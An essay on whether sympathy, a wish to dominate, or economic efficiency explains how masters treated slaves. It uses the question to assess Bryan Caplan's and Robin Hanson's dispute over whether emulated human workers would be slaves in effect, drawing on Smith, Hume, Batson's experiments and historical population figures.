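# Sympathy, dominance and efficiency as explanations of slavery, and what they predict for emulated workers

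## Emulated workers and the dispute about their treatment

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has yet made one of a human being. The economist Robin Hanson (2016) described a future in which such models do nearly all the work in *The Age of Em*. Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, objected to much of the book, including its account of how these workers would live. Caplan expected most of them to be slaves in effect, while Hanson saw no good reason to expect that. Their disagreement rested on an older question about why people with power over others so often treat them tolerably. Caplan gave much of the credit to sympathy, and Hanson gave most of it to efficiency. The difference matters much more for a worker whom nobody pities than for one whom others both pity and need.

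### What an emulation is

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, follow a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions but will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would have the memory trace, or would report that it had none. Caplan and Hanson were arguing about emulations in this strict sense, workers with the skills, the memories and presumably the dislikes of the people whose brains were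 copied.

To build an emulated worker, researchers would have to record a living brain's activity, map its structure, and fit a model to both. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a mapping process that destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each one, usually under an electron microscope. Software then traces the cells from section to section, and people correct its mistakes.

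The nearest thing to an emulated worker so far is a fruit fly, which the startup Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it had "uploaded". The Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука explained in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) that the map of the fly's 139,255 neurons records which cells touch and how often, but not how strong a signal passes between them. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the University of Warwick says in *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* that a full map of their connections is far beyond present technical and economic means.

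### The parts of Hanson's scenario that matter here

Hanson, who calls emulations "ems", assumes that they will one day be cheap to make, perhaps within a century, and applies standard findings from economics and other sciences to a world that contains them. Most of the resulting detail, such as cooling pipes and courtship, is irrelevant to his dispute with Caplan, but five features are relevant.

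Anyone with access to an emulation and blank hardware can make a copy, which starts with the same memories and habits and then has its own experiences. An employer can train one worker and then copy it a million times. Hanson also assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so nobody can redesign an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. Anyone who wants a certain kind of worker must therefore find a human who is already roughly that kind and scan him. Much of the later argument was about which few people, out of billions, employers would pick.

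Copying pushes wages down. Suppose that the hardware for one emulation costs 10 a day to rent and run, and that the emulation's work sells for 50. Anyone who pays for one more copy gains 40 a day, so people keep adding copies until the wage has fallen most of the way to 10. Hanson estimates that once about a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs, along with a thousand useful tweaks, almost all wages lie within roughly a factor of four of the hardware cost. He calls this near subsistence, and notes that most humans before the industrial era lived on such wages. Low wages also limit what an owner could take from a slave, which is one reason he thinks slavery is possible in this world but hardly profitable.

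Emulations can run at different speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. The typical worker in the scenario is a "kilo-em", which thinks a thousand times as fast as a human. If a human checked on such a worker once a day, the worker would experience about two years and nine months between checks. Ordinary people therefore could not supervise these workers closely, and anyone who wanted to rule emulations by watching them would need other emulations to do it.

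Because the first scans destroy the brain, the first emulations must come from people who agree to lose their bodies or from people killed without their consent. Hanson supposes that they come from volunteers, high earners at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. Such volunteers presumably expect to wake to a life worth having.

Ordinary humans no longer earn wages. They owned everything the new economy grew from, and they live away from the emulations' crowded cities, most of them comfortably retired on their investments. Caplan, in his review on the economics website Econlib, compared them with shareholders, who do none of the hands-on work but are still rich and ultimately in charge. At the start, ordinary humans therefore own the emulations and write the laws about them, and they may or may not regard an emulation as one of their own.

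### Sympathy, dominance and efficiency

In this dispute, sympathy is concern for another being's welfare that moves a person to help that being or spare it harm, even if it is a stranger and even if doing so requires a sacrifice. For example, a man acts from sympathy when he misses his train to stay with a stranger who has fainted on the platform.

The dominance motive is a wish to command others for its own sake. People show it when they give up profit to command others. For example, a café owner might make his waiters ask permission to sit down, and keep the rule because he enjoys commanding them, even though he loses a good waiter over it every few months.

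On the efficiency explanation, people treat each other in whatever way gets the work done at the least cost. A bakery might let its night baker choose his own hours because the bread comes out better and nobody has to stay up to watch him. He would then be treated well whether or not anyone there cared about him.

The dominance motive entered the debate when Hanson tried to explain Caplan's prediction that emulations would be extremely docile. In *My Caplan Turing Test* (Overcoming Bias, July 2016), Hanson suggested that the prediction might rest on a "passion for domination": people who treat well the creatures they respect might also enjoy dominating those they do not, even at some loss of output. Caplan did not take up the suggestion. Although he had defended sympathy as an explanation, he replied on Econlib (2016) with an argument from efficiency, saying that docile slaves are more profitable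 because the owner need not spend resources on torturing and scaring them. The dominance motive still deserves consideration because it may explain part of the historical record, even if neither economist relied on it.

Caplan's answer also clarifies his disagreement with Hanson. Both think efficiency matters, but they disagree about whether it would favor slavery without sympathy. Caplan thinks self-interest often favors slavery and sympathy restrains it. Hanson thinks self-interest already discourages slavery for most complex work, so much less depends on anyone's feelings.

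"Efficient" can mean most profitable for the owner or best for everyone counted together. On an invented farm, forced labour produces a crop worth 100. Food and guards cost the owner 40, so he keeps 60. The workers bear pain and a loss of freedom that they would value at 90, so the total for everyone is 100 − 40 − 90, or −30. With free labour the crop is worth only 80 and wages take 50, which leaves the owner 30. If the labourers' effort and upkeep come to 35, they are 15 better off, and the total is 45. Forced labour is therefore more efficient in the first sense but much less efficient in the second, and the owner will choose it if nothing restrains him.

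Hanson mostly uses the first sense when he writes about history. In *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias, he noted that owners did not immediately convert slavery into debts or ransoms, and inferred that it was sometimes "locally efficient", leaving aside its larger social costs. He added that plantation slaves plausibly produced more under the threat of pain, though their own welfare was lower. Evidence that slavery makes the world poorer therefore does not show that an owner would give it up, because that decision depends only on the owner's own profits and losses.

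### The course of the exchange

Caplan's review appeared on Econlib in early June 2016, within a week of the book's publication. It made ten criticisms, several of them about wording. One was that Hanson claimed to stay out of the philosophy of mind but wrote throughout as if emulations were as human as his readers. Caplan also asked why employers would not copy the most robot-like humans they could find, humble workaholics content to serve, and why they would not drive their workers with hunger, pain and the threat of sudden death. Hanson had argued in the book that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain today, which suggests that it is a poor motivator. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if treated this way. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution if they failed and, he said, worked harder as a result.

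Hanson answered within days in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that he saw no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves, though he had been careful not to claim that none ever would be. Most people in history had not been slaves, he argued, even under strong competition. Threats of pain seemed to help only with routine physical labour, and the best comparison for emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates that way. He doubted that torture would make such people more productive in the long run.

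In a rejoinder on Econlib in June 2016, Caplan wrote, "If they're not free to quit, I think exactly that." He argued that the research on motivation Hanson relied on had studied workers who could leave, and that Soviet and Nazi camps had low output because they existed mainly to crush hated enemies and only secondarily to produce. He offered a single but powerful example, the Soviet bomb. It is hard to generalise from this example because it involves a handful of elite scientists, and it does not by itself show how much fear, rather than something else, motivated them.

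Hanson challenged Caplan to audit five random pages of the book, and Caplan reported that they were 80 per cent wrong. Using Caplan's own details, Hanson counted 63 per cent, and half of that depended on taking emulations to be literally robot-like. Caplan pointed him to the literature on the economics of slavery. Hanson read some of it and published his slavery post on Overcoming Bias. In it he treated control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate rights that an owner may bundle in different ways, and he found no support for the idea that all emulations would be slaves. The blogger Bradley Hansen, who said he did not know what an "em" was, responded on 3 July in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016). He complained that the literature review had been too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. His warning is worth remembering, because a few days' reading is a weak basis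 for a claim about several thousand years of slavery.

By 19 July Caplan (2016) had restated his reasoning and said that Hanson had overstated it. His view was that a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves in effect, with little human personality, not that every one would be fully a slave with none. He expected this because humans would feel too little sympathy for emulations to stand in the owners' way. He added that he does not believe emulations would be conscious. If he is right, they would suffer no more than paper in a shredder, humans would be rich and safe, and the outcome would be great. How emulations would be treated is a separate question from whether that treatment would be bad for them, so someone could accept his forecast and still find it horrifying.

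Hanson reviewed the debate the next day in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias. He thought the core issue was that Caplan expected competition to turn workers into docile slaves unless strong moral feelings prevented it. After a lunch with Caplan, he wrote the "Turing test" post on the same blog, in which he tried to state Caplan's view so well that Caplan would accept it as his own. The post listed nine ways the world would be harsher without sympathy, in Caplan's view. Caplan graded the list on Econlib on 28 July, accepting some items, qualifying others and rejecting two.

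The two men debated at New York's Soho Forum that October, but the motion was whether robots would come to dominate the world and end human wages, not how emulations would be treated (Caplan, Econlib, 2016). They returned to the treatment of emulations in July 2017, when Hanson offered on Overcoming Bias to bet $10,000 that people in a survey would attribute feelings to human-like robot characters. Caplan declined on Econlib (2017) and proposed bets on legal rights instead. A few days later, he wrote on Econlib (2017) that he was willing to risk $500 on a survey, but the two had still not agreed on terms.

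### What turns on the answer

Workers today are usually protected both by being hard to replace and by being seen as people. Easy copying would remove the first protection, and Caplan doubts that the second would remain. If decent treatment has depended mainly on sympathy, workers who are easy to copy and seem less than human would not receive it, even under good economic institutions. Much of it should survive, however, if it has depended mainly on the difficulty of getting careful, inventive work out of frightened people, because a faithful copy of a human mind would presumably work as badly under terror as the original.

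Nobody can observe emulated workers, but many people in history lacked one or both protections. Victors could kill or sell captives, owners could replace field hands at the next auction, and the law counted slaves as property. The best evidence on which of the two economists was closer to the truth is how masters treated these people, and why that treatment differed so much between places and kinds of work.

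## The claim that sympathy shapes social outcomes

The treatment of slaves and captives can help decide between Caplan and Hanson only where their views predict different things. Hanson's "Turing test" post on Overcoming Bias makes nine claims about a world without sympathy even for strangers, which include some predictions of this kind. Caplan's grades for these claims on Econlib show how much of the list he was willing to defend.

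### Nine claims and Caplan's grades

| What would differ without sympathy | Caplan's grade | Caplan's comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Law and courts would often favour different disputants. | Correct | None |
| 2. Free workers would more often face harsh evaluations, punishment and firing. | None of its own | See claim 3 |
| 3. Owners and managers would know much better which workers were doing a good job. | Partly correct | The main trouble is that managers are squeamish about acting on what they know. If they were less squeamish, they would also try to find out more. |
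| 4. The US would invade and enslave Canada tomorrow. | Incorrect | Prudence is also against it, but the US would refrain even if it paid. |
| 5. After most wars, the victors would enslave the losers. | Partly correct | Most wars do not end in abject defeat. Where one did, slavery would follow. |
| 6. Modern slaves would earn their owners much more than they would as free workers. | Correct | A worker's credible threat to quit has a massive effect on who gets the money. |
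| 7. Owners would have treated domestic, artisan and city slaves much more harshly. | Partly correct | Owners felt for the domestic slaves they saw every day. Artisans and city slaves did better because owners knew too little about their productivity. |
| 8. Fewer slaves would have gained their freedom by gift or purchase. | Partly correct | Sympathy explains most gifts. Owners also had selfish reasons to offer rewards, which some slaves used to buy themselves out. |
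| 9. Most of the world's people would be slaves today. | Incorrect | That would take many major wars ending in the abject defeat of large populations. |

Caplan wrote nothing directly under the claim about harsh evaluations, so his remark about squeamish managers probably answers both claims about the workplace.

He attributes at least one of the kindnesses on the list, the better treatment of artisans, to efficiency rather than sympathy. An owner who cannot tell whether his carpenter could have finished two more chairs this week cannot confidently punish him for the shortfall, and may do better by letting him keep part of what the chairs sell for.

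Caplan accepted that modern slaves would be much more profitable than free workers. Suppose a worker produces 60 a day and could earn 50 elsewhere. Her employer has to pay her at least 50, which leaves him at most 10. If she could not leave and could live on 20, he could keep 40 even if she produced no more. His gain would shrink if she produced less. John Hare, who commented on Caplan's post, had employed a prisoner on work release and found him more productive when he later worked as a free man. Hare said the prisoner had not dared to disagree, because he could be sent back to his cell over any complaint. Another commenter, Miguel Madeira, replied that the owner still gains if the lost output is less than the saving on wages. In the example, he would gain as long as her output fell by less than 30.

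### Canada

Hanson took Caplan to be predicting that the United States would invade Canada tomorrow. Caplan replied that invading would be imprudent whatever Americans felt. He claimed instead that the United States would not invade and enslave Canada even if it could do so profitably, and that few Americans would even consider it.

Peace with Canada is therefore no evidence for either man's explanation. Suppose that conquest would yield 100 and would cost 150 in soldiers, garrisons, sabotage and lost trade. Even a country with no sympathy would not invade. The two explanations make different predictions only if the cost falls below the yield, for example to 60. Self-interest would then favour an invasion, while Caplan would expect Americans to pass up a gain of 40. Nobody can run this experiment, but some conquests in history did cost little, and how those conquerors behaved is better evidence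 than peace with Canada.

Caplan remarks that few Americans would consider an invasion, but sympathy may not be the reason. Someone who never considers robbing his neighbour is not weighing the neighbour's distress against the value of what he could steal. He may be following a rule, or avoiding an act he would be ashamed of. Caplan counts both motives as sympathy, and they are certainly not efficiency, but a rule, unlike pity, can protect people whom nobody pities.

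### Hanson's reply from three literatures

Hanson replied that the nine claims were surprisingly different from the impression he had got from reading economists. He concluded from law and economics, the study of how legal rules affect incentives, that efficiency usually decides who wins a dispute and that sympathy has a real but minor influence. For example, a court might make a railway pay for crops that its sparks set alight because fitting a spark guard is cheaper than moving the fields, even if the judge has no particular sympathy for farmers.

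Hanson concluded from organisation theory that firms have far more trouble motivating workers and measuring their performance than Caplan supposed. Even a hard-hearted manager will probably be mild with two programmers if he does not know which of them caused a delay. Hanson also concluded from the literature on slavery that owners were gentler with slaves in complex jobs because they needed those slaves to work well, and that harsher treatment would not have earned the owners much more. He inferred that enslaving modern workers would not earn much more either.

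These were impressions of large fields, and the post named no individual studies. They also mix the two senses of "efficient", since courts would be weighing everyone's gains and losses and owners only their own. A court can weigh losses only after somebody has decided whose losses count. On the invented farm, a judge would forbid forced labour if the workers' pain counted, but not if only the owners' interests did. Efficiency cannot determine whose losses should count, and sympathy may well have influenced that decision.

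### What "main driver" could mean

A commenter on Overcoming Bias quoted Hanson as saying that Caplan considered moral reluctance the "main reason" most humans today are not harshly treated slaves. Yet Caplan denied that most people would be slaves without sympathy. These positions are hard to reconcile unless "main reason" is defined more precisely. The phrase could have at least three meanings, and historians or psychologists could look for evidence on each.

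One way to test whether sympathy shapes an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would change if sympathy vanished and incentives stayed the same. This is hard to answer because many of a person's incentives come from other people's sympathy. A factory owner who feels nothing for his workers still has to deal with inspectors, juries and customers who do. If he alone lost his sympathy, the workers might notice little difference, but if everybody lost it, the inspectors would stop coming. Caplan is talking about everybody, so the incentives to hold fixed are the ones that would remain in a world without pity, such as the cost of guards, the risk of sabotage and the difficulty of judging someone's work. Even then, the test can miss a real cause. If pity and expense would each have been enough to prevent an invasion, removing only one of them changes nothing.

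Caplan's explanation for the treatment of domestic slaves, that owners felt more for people they saw every day, assumes that owners had similar incentives in the house and the field. But a cook could poison her owner's food. Hesse Kassel, another commenter on Caplan's post, argued that controlling slaves by force becomes costlier and riskier the closer they are to people the owner values, which gives the owner a reason to use rewards in the house that he does not need in the field. A fair test would compare slaves who had the same work and the same chances of revenge, but different claims on the owner's affection. Such pairs may be rare, because sympathy and interest often go together. Caplan himself wrote on Bet On It that empathy exists primarily to encourage cooperation between humans, and if so, people will tend to feel most for those whose cooperation they need.

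The most direct evidence that something other than efficiency shapes social outcomes is people forgoing profit to spare others. If the owner of the invented farm chose free labour, he would give up half his profit for his workers' freedom, which an owner who cared only about profit would not do. His motive might not be sympathy, since he may want his neighbours' approval or fear for his soul. The size of the sacrifice also matters, because a man who gives up a tenth of his profit because he cannot bear to whip anyone may still keep his slaves if freeing them would ruin him.

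### Adam Smith on sympathy and conscience

The debate over how much sympathy restrains people dates back to at least the eighteenth century. Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher who later wrote *The Wealth of Nations*, opened *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) by claiming that even very selfish people care about what happens to others. He wrote that they need others to be happy, though they gain nothing from it except the pleasure of seeing it.

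Smith used "sympathy" more broadly than Caplan and Hanson did. Weinstein (2019), in *Adam Smith on Slavery*, describes it as a capacity for fellow-feeling: people imagine themselves in another person's situation and then judge whether his reaction is fitting. If a man stubs his toe and swears for ten minutes, onlookers who cannot imagine being so angry will disapprove. Sympathy in this sense does not always lead people to help.

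Adam Smith thought sympathy was weak at a distance. He imagined how a humane European would react if an earthquake swallowed China and all its inhabitants. The man would express his sorrow, perhaps speculate about the effect on trade, and then go about his business. If he were going to lose his little finger the next day, he would lie awake that night, but he would sleep soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people he had never seen.

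The next part of the passage bears most on Caplan's claim. Smith asked whether this man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger, and was sure that nobody would. Since the man cares more about his finger, something else must restrain him. Smith's answer was conscience, the judgement of an imagined impartial spectator, who reminds a man that he is only one of the multitude and in no respect better than anyone else in it. He called benevolence a "feeble spark" by comparison, and said that people usually act on such occasions from a love of what is honourable and of the dignity of their own characters.

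This is a thought experiment, and Smith's confidence that no such villain ever lived is hard to share. But if he was roughly right, Americans could forgo a profit and leave Canada alone without feeling much for Canadians. Their restraint would be moral, as Caplan says, but it would depend on whom they counted as part of the multitude. People can learn to include others without feeling sympathy for them, and can also be taught to exclude them.

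Smith also noticed that the people who are worst off do not get the most sympathy. People sympathise strongly with someone who is visibly wounded or close to death. They seldom feel much for someone who is merely poor, and they despise beggars, but they feel so much for a rich man who has lost everything that his creditors often help to support him. By this account, someone born into hard labour would get less pity than someone who had recently fallen into it, even if their daily lives were the same.

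Smith thought that closeness made sympathy easier. In Weinstein's summary, masters who worked beside their slaves in the same conditions were often kind and thought of them as faithful friends. As societies grew richer, masters' lives grew so distant from those of their slaves that the masters stopped sympathising with them or even thinking of them as human. Masters also had a reason to resist sympathy. Sympathising with someone who has been wronged partly means sharing his resentment of whoever wronged him, so a master who sympathised with his slaves would have to resent himself. Weinstein concludes that Smith did not expect sympathy to soften masters, though he seems to have thought that it could move abolitionists. In his lectures, Smith described another obstacle, the pleasure that people take in domineering.

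Closeness did little to increase Smith's own sympathy, perhaps because familiarity can make a wrong seem ordinary. Scottish law bound coal miners to their employers for life unless the employer released them, and could bind their children too. Weinstein observes that Smith showed more feeling for enslaved Africans than for these miners, who worked in his own country, and that he took some trouble to explain why the miners' condition was milder than slavery.

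Smith thought people could sometimes behave decently without affection. He allowed in the same book that a society could hold together, as it does among merchants, because its members found one another useful. Hanson could easily accept this, but it leaves out anyone who has nothing to trade and cannot retaliate.

### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume, Smith's friend, considered such beings in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he argued that justice exists only because it is useful to society. By justice he chiefly meant the rules that protect people's possessions. He imagined different circumstances and asked whether the rules would still be useful. If nature supplied everything in unlimited quantities, nobody would need property, just as nobody owns the air. People would not need it either if everyone cared as much for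 others as for himself. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will keep them afloat without asking whose it is. Hume inferred that justice depends entirely on conditions between these extremes, where goods are somewhat scarce and people somewhat selfish.

He then imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment, however badly they were provoked. He argued that people gain from rules of justice because others could otherwise make trouble for them, which these creatures could not do. Rules restraining humans in their dealings with the creatures would therefore have no use, and since justice, in his view, comes only from usefulness, the creatures would have no rights and no property. Humans would still be "bound, by the laws of humanity," to treat them gently, but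 compassion and kindness would be the only check on what humans did to them.

Hume said that humans are plainly in this position with regard to animals. He added that the great superiority of Europeans over American Indians had tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in the same position, and that they had then thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". So in his own example, compassion failed to protect people who were not powerless, because the stronger side believed they were.

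The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, took Hume to be considering a possible class of slaves. Few real slaves fitted his description completely, since even a chained man can break a tool. A slave who kept the accounts could do a great deal of damage, so even an owner with no compassion had reason to keep him contented. Hume's division suggests that Caplan and Hanson may both be right about different people, with efficiency protecting those who can make bad treatment expensive and sympathy mattering most for those who cannot.

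A serious objection to Hume is that he denies justice to those who need it most. His defenders reply that he excluded powerless creatures from justice but not from morality, since humanity still requires people to be gentle with them. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that this protection is too weak to rely on. On Hume's account, people can feel for every thinking being but rarely act on that feeling outside a small circle, and he did not consider them vicious for stopping there. Gentle treatment also leaves the inequality in place, because it gives the creatures no power. Worst of all, nobody has to protect the creatures' interests when they conflict with his own, so the creatures are unprotected when a master could gain by hurting them, which is when they most need protection.

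Zagorac also discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge. The crew of an advanced spaceship meet rational beings whose planet is about to become uninhabitable. The crew can move them to an equally good planet, but the beings, who understand the danger, refuse to go, and the crew move them by force. The crew act out of kindness but give the beings no say, and a sympathetic owner can treat his slaves the same way.

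These criticisms are about what people owe to the powerless, so they challenge Hume's moral claims much more than his predictions about how the powerless will be treated. Someone who thinks compassion is a poor safeguard should expect creatures with no other safeguard to fare badly, which is what Caplan expects.

A weak point in the forecast is its assumption that only the victims' own resentment counts. Smith thought that bystanders could resent an injury on a victim's behalf. *Parents, Politicians, and the Public* explains that he also objected to Hume that citizens who approve of a just punishment are not all thinking about the public interest. Collison, who wrote the paper, defends Hume by arguing that Smith overlooked some of the causes Hume relied on. But if bystanders do resent injuries to slaves, and have votes or guns, a master may have to fear them even when he has nothing to fear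 from his slaves. Hume thought that people's regard for justice widens as societies have more dealings with one another. That would help the powerless only if someone found it useful to include them, or felt strongly enough to do so.

### How far sympathy reaches in experiments

All of this assumes that people sometimes care about others for the others' sake. The French moralist La Rochefoucauld denied it, calling even the most disinterested love a kind of bargain from which self-love expects to gain. According to Batson and Shaw's *Evidence for Altruism* (1991), psychologists long assumed that all deliberate action is similarly self-interested. According to the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), C. Daniel Batson proposes instead that empathic concern, an emotion felt for someone else in need, makes that person's welfare a goal in itself.

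A selfish person might also help someone who is suffering, because watching is unpleasant and helping ends the unpleasantness. To distinguish this motive from sympathy, Batson let people leave instead of helping. Someone who wants only to feel better will leave, whereas someone who wants the victim to suffer less has a reason to stay, since leaving does nothing for the victim.

In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues tested this with 44 female students. Each watched another young woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and then could take the remaining shocks in her place. The researchers varied empathy with a questionnaire supposedly filled in by Elaine. Some participants saw answers much like their own, and others saw answers that were opposite or clearly different. The researchers also told some participants that they could leave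 if they did not swap places, and told the others that they would have to watch eight more shocks.

Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies*, a teaching guide, gives the results. Among participants with high empathy, 82 per cent took Elaine's place when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, and 91 per cent did so when they could leave. Among those with low empathy, the figures were 62 and 18 per cent. Batson had predicted this pattern, but the groups were small. If each had eleven women, the difference between 82 and 91 per cent is one woman, and the difference between 62 and 18 per cent is about five.

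Later experiments make the result more credible. In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that psychologists have used the same logic more than half a dozen times and have consistently found that people who feel little empathic concern help less when escape is easy. A 1983 study, described by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, separated empathy from personal distress and recorded how many rounds of shocks each participant offered to take. Among people who had to keep watching, those who felt distress were more likely to help than those who felt empathy, so sympathy is not always the strongest reason to help. The pattern is less clear in children. In one experiment that varied how easily children could escape, those who were generally empathic offered more help, but those who felt more for the particular victim did not offer significantly more.

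Conscience, as Smith describes it, could also produce the pattern Batson found. A participant who believes that she ought to help cannot escape that belief by leaving the room. In *Effects of Personal Norms and Responsibility Denial on Volunteering to Help*, Oster examined personal norms as a possible alternative to Batson's explanation. The choice between the two explanations may not matter much for Caplan's purposes, since both involve moral motives that can lead people to make sacrifices. It would matter for anyone who follows the norm only towards people like himself.

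The experiments are better evidence that such motives exist than that they can restrain an owner. Batson's participants saw one identified victim, Elaine, and helping her meant a few unpleasant minutes. None of them made money from her shocks. The experiments therefore do not test Smith's guess about a hundred million strangers, or show how people act when sparing someone costs them a year's income.

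These experiments do suggest that sympathy is easy to reduce. Elaine was a fellow student in every version, but when her tastes were unfamiliar, most participants who could leave did so and let the shocks continue. Masters and slaves have usually differed in much more than their tastes. In Batson's experiment, most of the women who felt little for Elaine still helped if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but a planter could easily avoid watching by living in town and hiring an overseer. Caplan said that overseers were selected for their lack of sympathy.

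## How rare slavery has been

Caplan and Hanson agreed that most people are not slaves, and argued about why. The legal scholar Jean Allain, in *Slavery Convention*, a short history of the anti-slavery treaties on a United Nations website, writes that slavery has been the rule over human history. Both can be true, because slavery can exist in almost every society while only a minority of people in each are slaves. The size of that minority depends partly on who counts as a slave.

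### Three definitions

Hanson's slavery post on Overcoming Bias sorted an owner's rights over pain, actions and income into four packages. Under full control, the owner decides nearly everything and threatens or inflicts pain to get particular tasks done. Hanson's examples are rowing a galley, digging silver, picking cotton and advancing on a simple front line. Under mixed control, the slave decides many details of the work, seldom suffers deliberate pain, and keeps some income or gains some status. Under debt, the slave owes a fixed sum or a share of his earnings but mostly chooses his own job and home. Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the slave or his associates, often on credit.

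An enslaved carpenter could live under any of these arrangements. His owner might whip him for each badly cut joint, or let him run the workshop and keep a tenth of the sales. The owner might also let him work anywhere in town if he paid the owner 5 a week, or accept 300 from the carpenter's brother and give up all claim to him.

This scheme makes slavery a matter of degree. Hanson writes that the harder it is for a worker to change jobs, the more he resembles a slave under mixed control, and he describes taxation as the way rulers extort money from the locals they "own". The scheme is useful for asking what an owner gains from each kind of control, but slaves are hard to count under it because it doesn't define the point at which a worker becomes a slave.

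The Slavery Convention of 1926, a League of Nations treaty, defines a slave as someone over whom another exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The definition covers a person's condition as well as legal status, so someone can be a slave in a country where the law does not recognise slave ownership. A second treaty in 1956 added debt bondage and serfdom as "practices similar to slavery". According to Allain, its negotiators dropped the word "servitude" because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had already forbidden servitude outright, and some governments wanted to abolish these practices gradually.

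In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons", without reference to ownership. Natal alienation means a slave has no claim on his parents or children that anyone else must respect. Patterson called the result social death, because the slave has no recognised place in the community except through his master.

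Patterson's definition exposes a weakness in Hanson's, which covers control over pain, actions and income but not the loss of family. A carpenter who ran his own workshop and was never whipped could still come home to find that his owner had sold his daughter. This example counts against Hanson's view that full control was the main reason to dislike slavery, and that the other packages were much closer to what people freely choose.

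### Indentured servants and conscripts

An indentured servant agreed to work for a master for several years, usually in return for passage to a colony. Engerman, Sutch and Wright write in *Slavery*, a chapter of a statistical history of the United States, that such servants made up most of the workforce in the seventeenth-century Upper South. Hanson described indenture as selling oneself into slavery for a limited time. Bradley Hansen called this "kind of odd" and said he knew of no historian who regarded the two as equivalent.

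Whether indenture counts as slavery is less clear under the treaties. A Virginia planter could sell the rest of a servant's term to another planter, which looks like a power of ownership, though he was selling a few years' labour rather than the man. Under the 1956 treaty, debt bondage exists if the value of the work does not go towards paying off the debt, or if the length and nature of the work are not limited. An honest indenture meets neither condition, since a fixed term of work pays for the voyage. Indenture more clearly fails Patterson's test, because it ended and did not pass to the servant's children.

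Colonial law shows how much those two features mattered. Some of the first African Americans in the Chesapeake colonies counted as servants who could expect freedom after a term of years. In 1664, as Engerman and colleagues recount, Maryland declared that all black people held there would serve for life, as would their children, and Virginia's policy was equally clear by the end of the decade. A man hoeing tobacco may have noticed little change in his working day, but he and his children had lost the prospect of freedom.

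Conscripts resemble slaves in a different way, because the state tells them where to go, punishes them if they run away, and decides what to pay them. By Hanson's three rights, a conscript may be closer to being fully controlled than the carpenter with the workshop, and Hanson calls drafted soldiers "slave-like". But Allain notes that the Forced Labour Convention of 1930 exempts military conscription, so governments did not class their own armies as forced labour. Most conscripts are not slaves by Patterson's definition either, since they keep their names and families and often come home with more honour than they had before.

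Caplan predicted that most emulations would be slaves "in effect", so his forecast depends on whether a worker can refuse or leave, regardless of who legally owns them. The historical figures mostly cover a narrower group, the people whom officials recorded as property.

### Shares of the population

Hanson wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and put their share at about 10 per cent in both the Roman Empire and the US South. The share varied much more between individual societies than these figures suggest.

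| Society | Slaves as a share of the population | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaica and Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), late 1700s | Almost 90% | Colonial counts |
| South Carolina, 1860 | 57.2% | Census |
| Mississippi, 1860 | 55.1% | Census |
| Korea, 1400s to 1600s | About 30%, with wide disagreement | Household registers and modern estimates |
| Tennessee, 1860 | About 25% | Census |
| Roman Italy, around 30 BC | 15% to 35% | Modern estimates |
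| New York, 1771 | Up to 12.2% | Count of black residents, most of them presumably slaves |
| Roman Empire | About 10% | Hanson's figure, without a source |

Hanson's figure for the US South was wrong. Hansen pointed out that slaves made up at least 25 per cent of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. The American Prospect, describing a map of the 1860 census, reports shares as high as 80 per cent in some counties along the coast and near the Mississippi. The Society Pages read 92.5 per cent for Issaquena County, Mississippi, from a blurred copy of the same map. Ten per cent would have been about right in 1680. Weber State University's *Statistics on Slavery* gives less than a tenth of the Southern population for that year and a third by 1790. Hansen's lower limit leaves out slave states on the northern edge, such as Delaware, which had fewer than 2,000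 slaves in 1860.

Hansen also disputed two other historical claims of Hanson's. Hanson had written that white men fathered only 1 to 2 per cent of slave babies. Hansen replied that up to 10 per cent of former slaves reported a white father when the interviewer was African American, and concluded that nobody knows the true figure. Hanson had also suggested credit market failures as one possible reason, though not the most likely, why owners did not convert slavery into debt. Hansen answered that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped planters buy slaves. This weakens the credit explanation but does not rule it out, because banks that lent to planters may not have lent slaves the money to buy their freedom.

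The Roman figures are much less certain. No count of slaves in Italy survives, so historians estimate the number from army sizes, city populations and guesses about how many slaves a household kept. Keith Hopkins put it at about two million out of six million people in the time of Augustus. Walter Scheidel later argued for between one million and one and a half million. By either estimate, slaves were much more common in Italy than in the empire as a whole.

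In Korea, it is uncertain who counts as a slave. The *nobi* were a hereditary class whom owners could buy, sell and bequeath. But many of them lived apart from their owners, farmed on their own account and paid a yearly tribute, and some historians prefer to call these people serfs. Hanson would presumably put them under the debt package.

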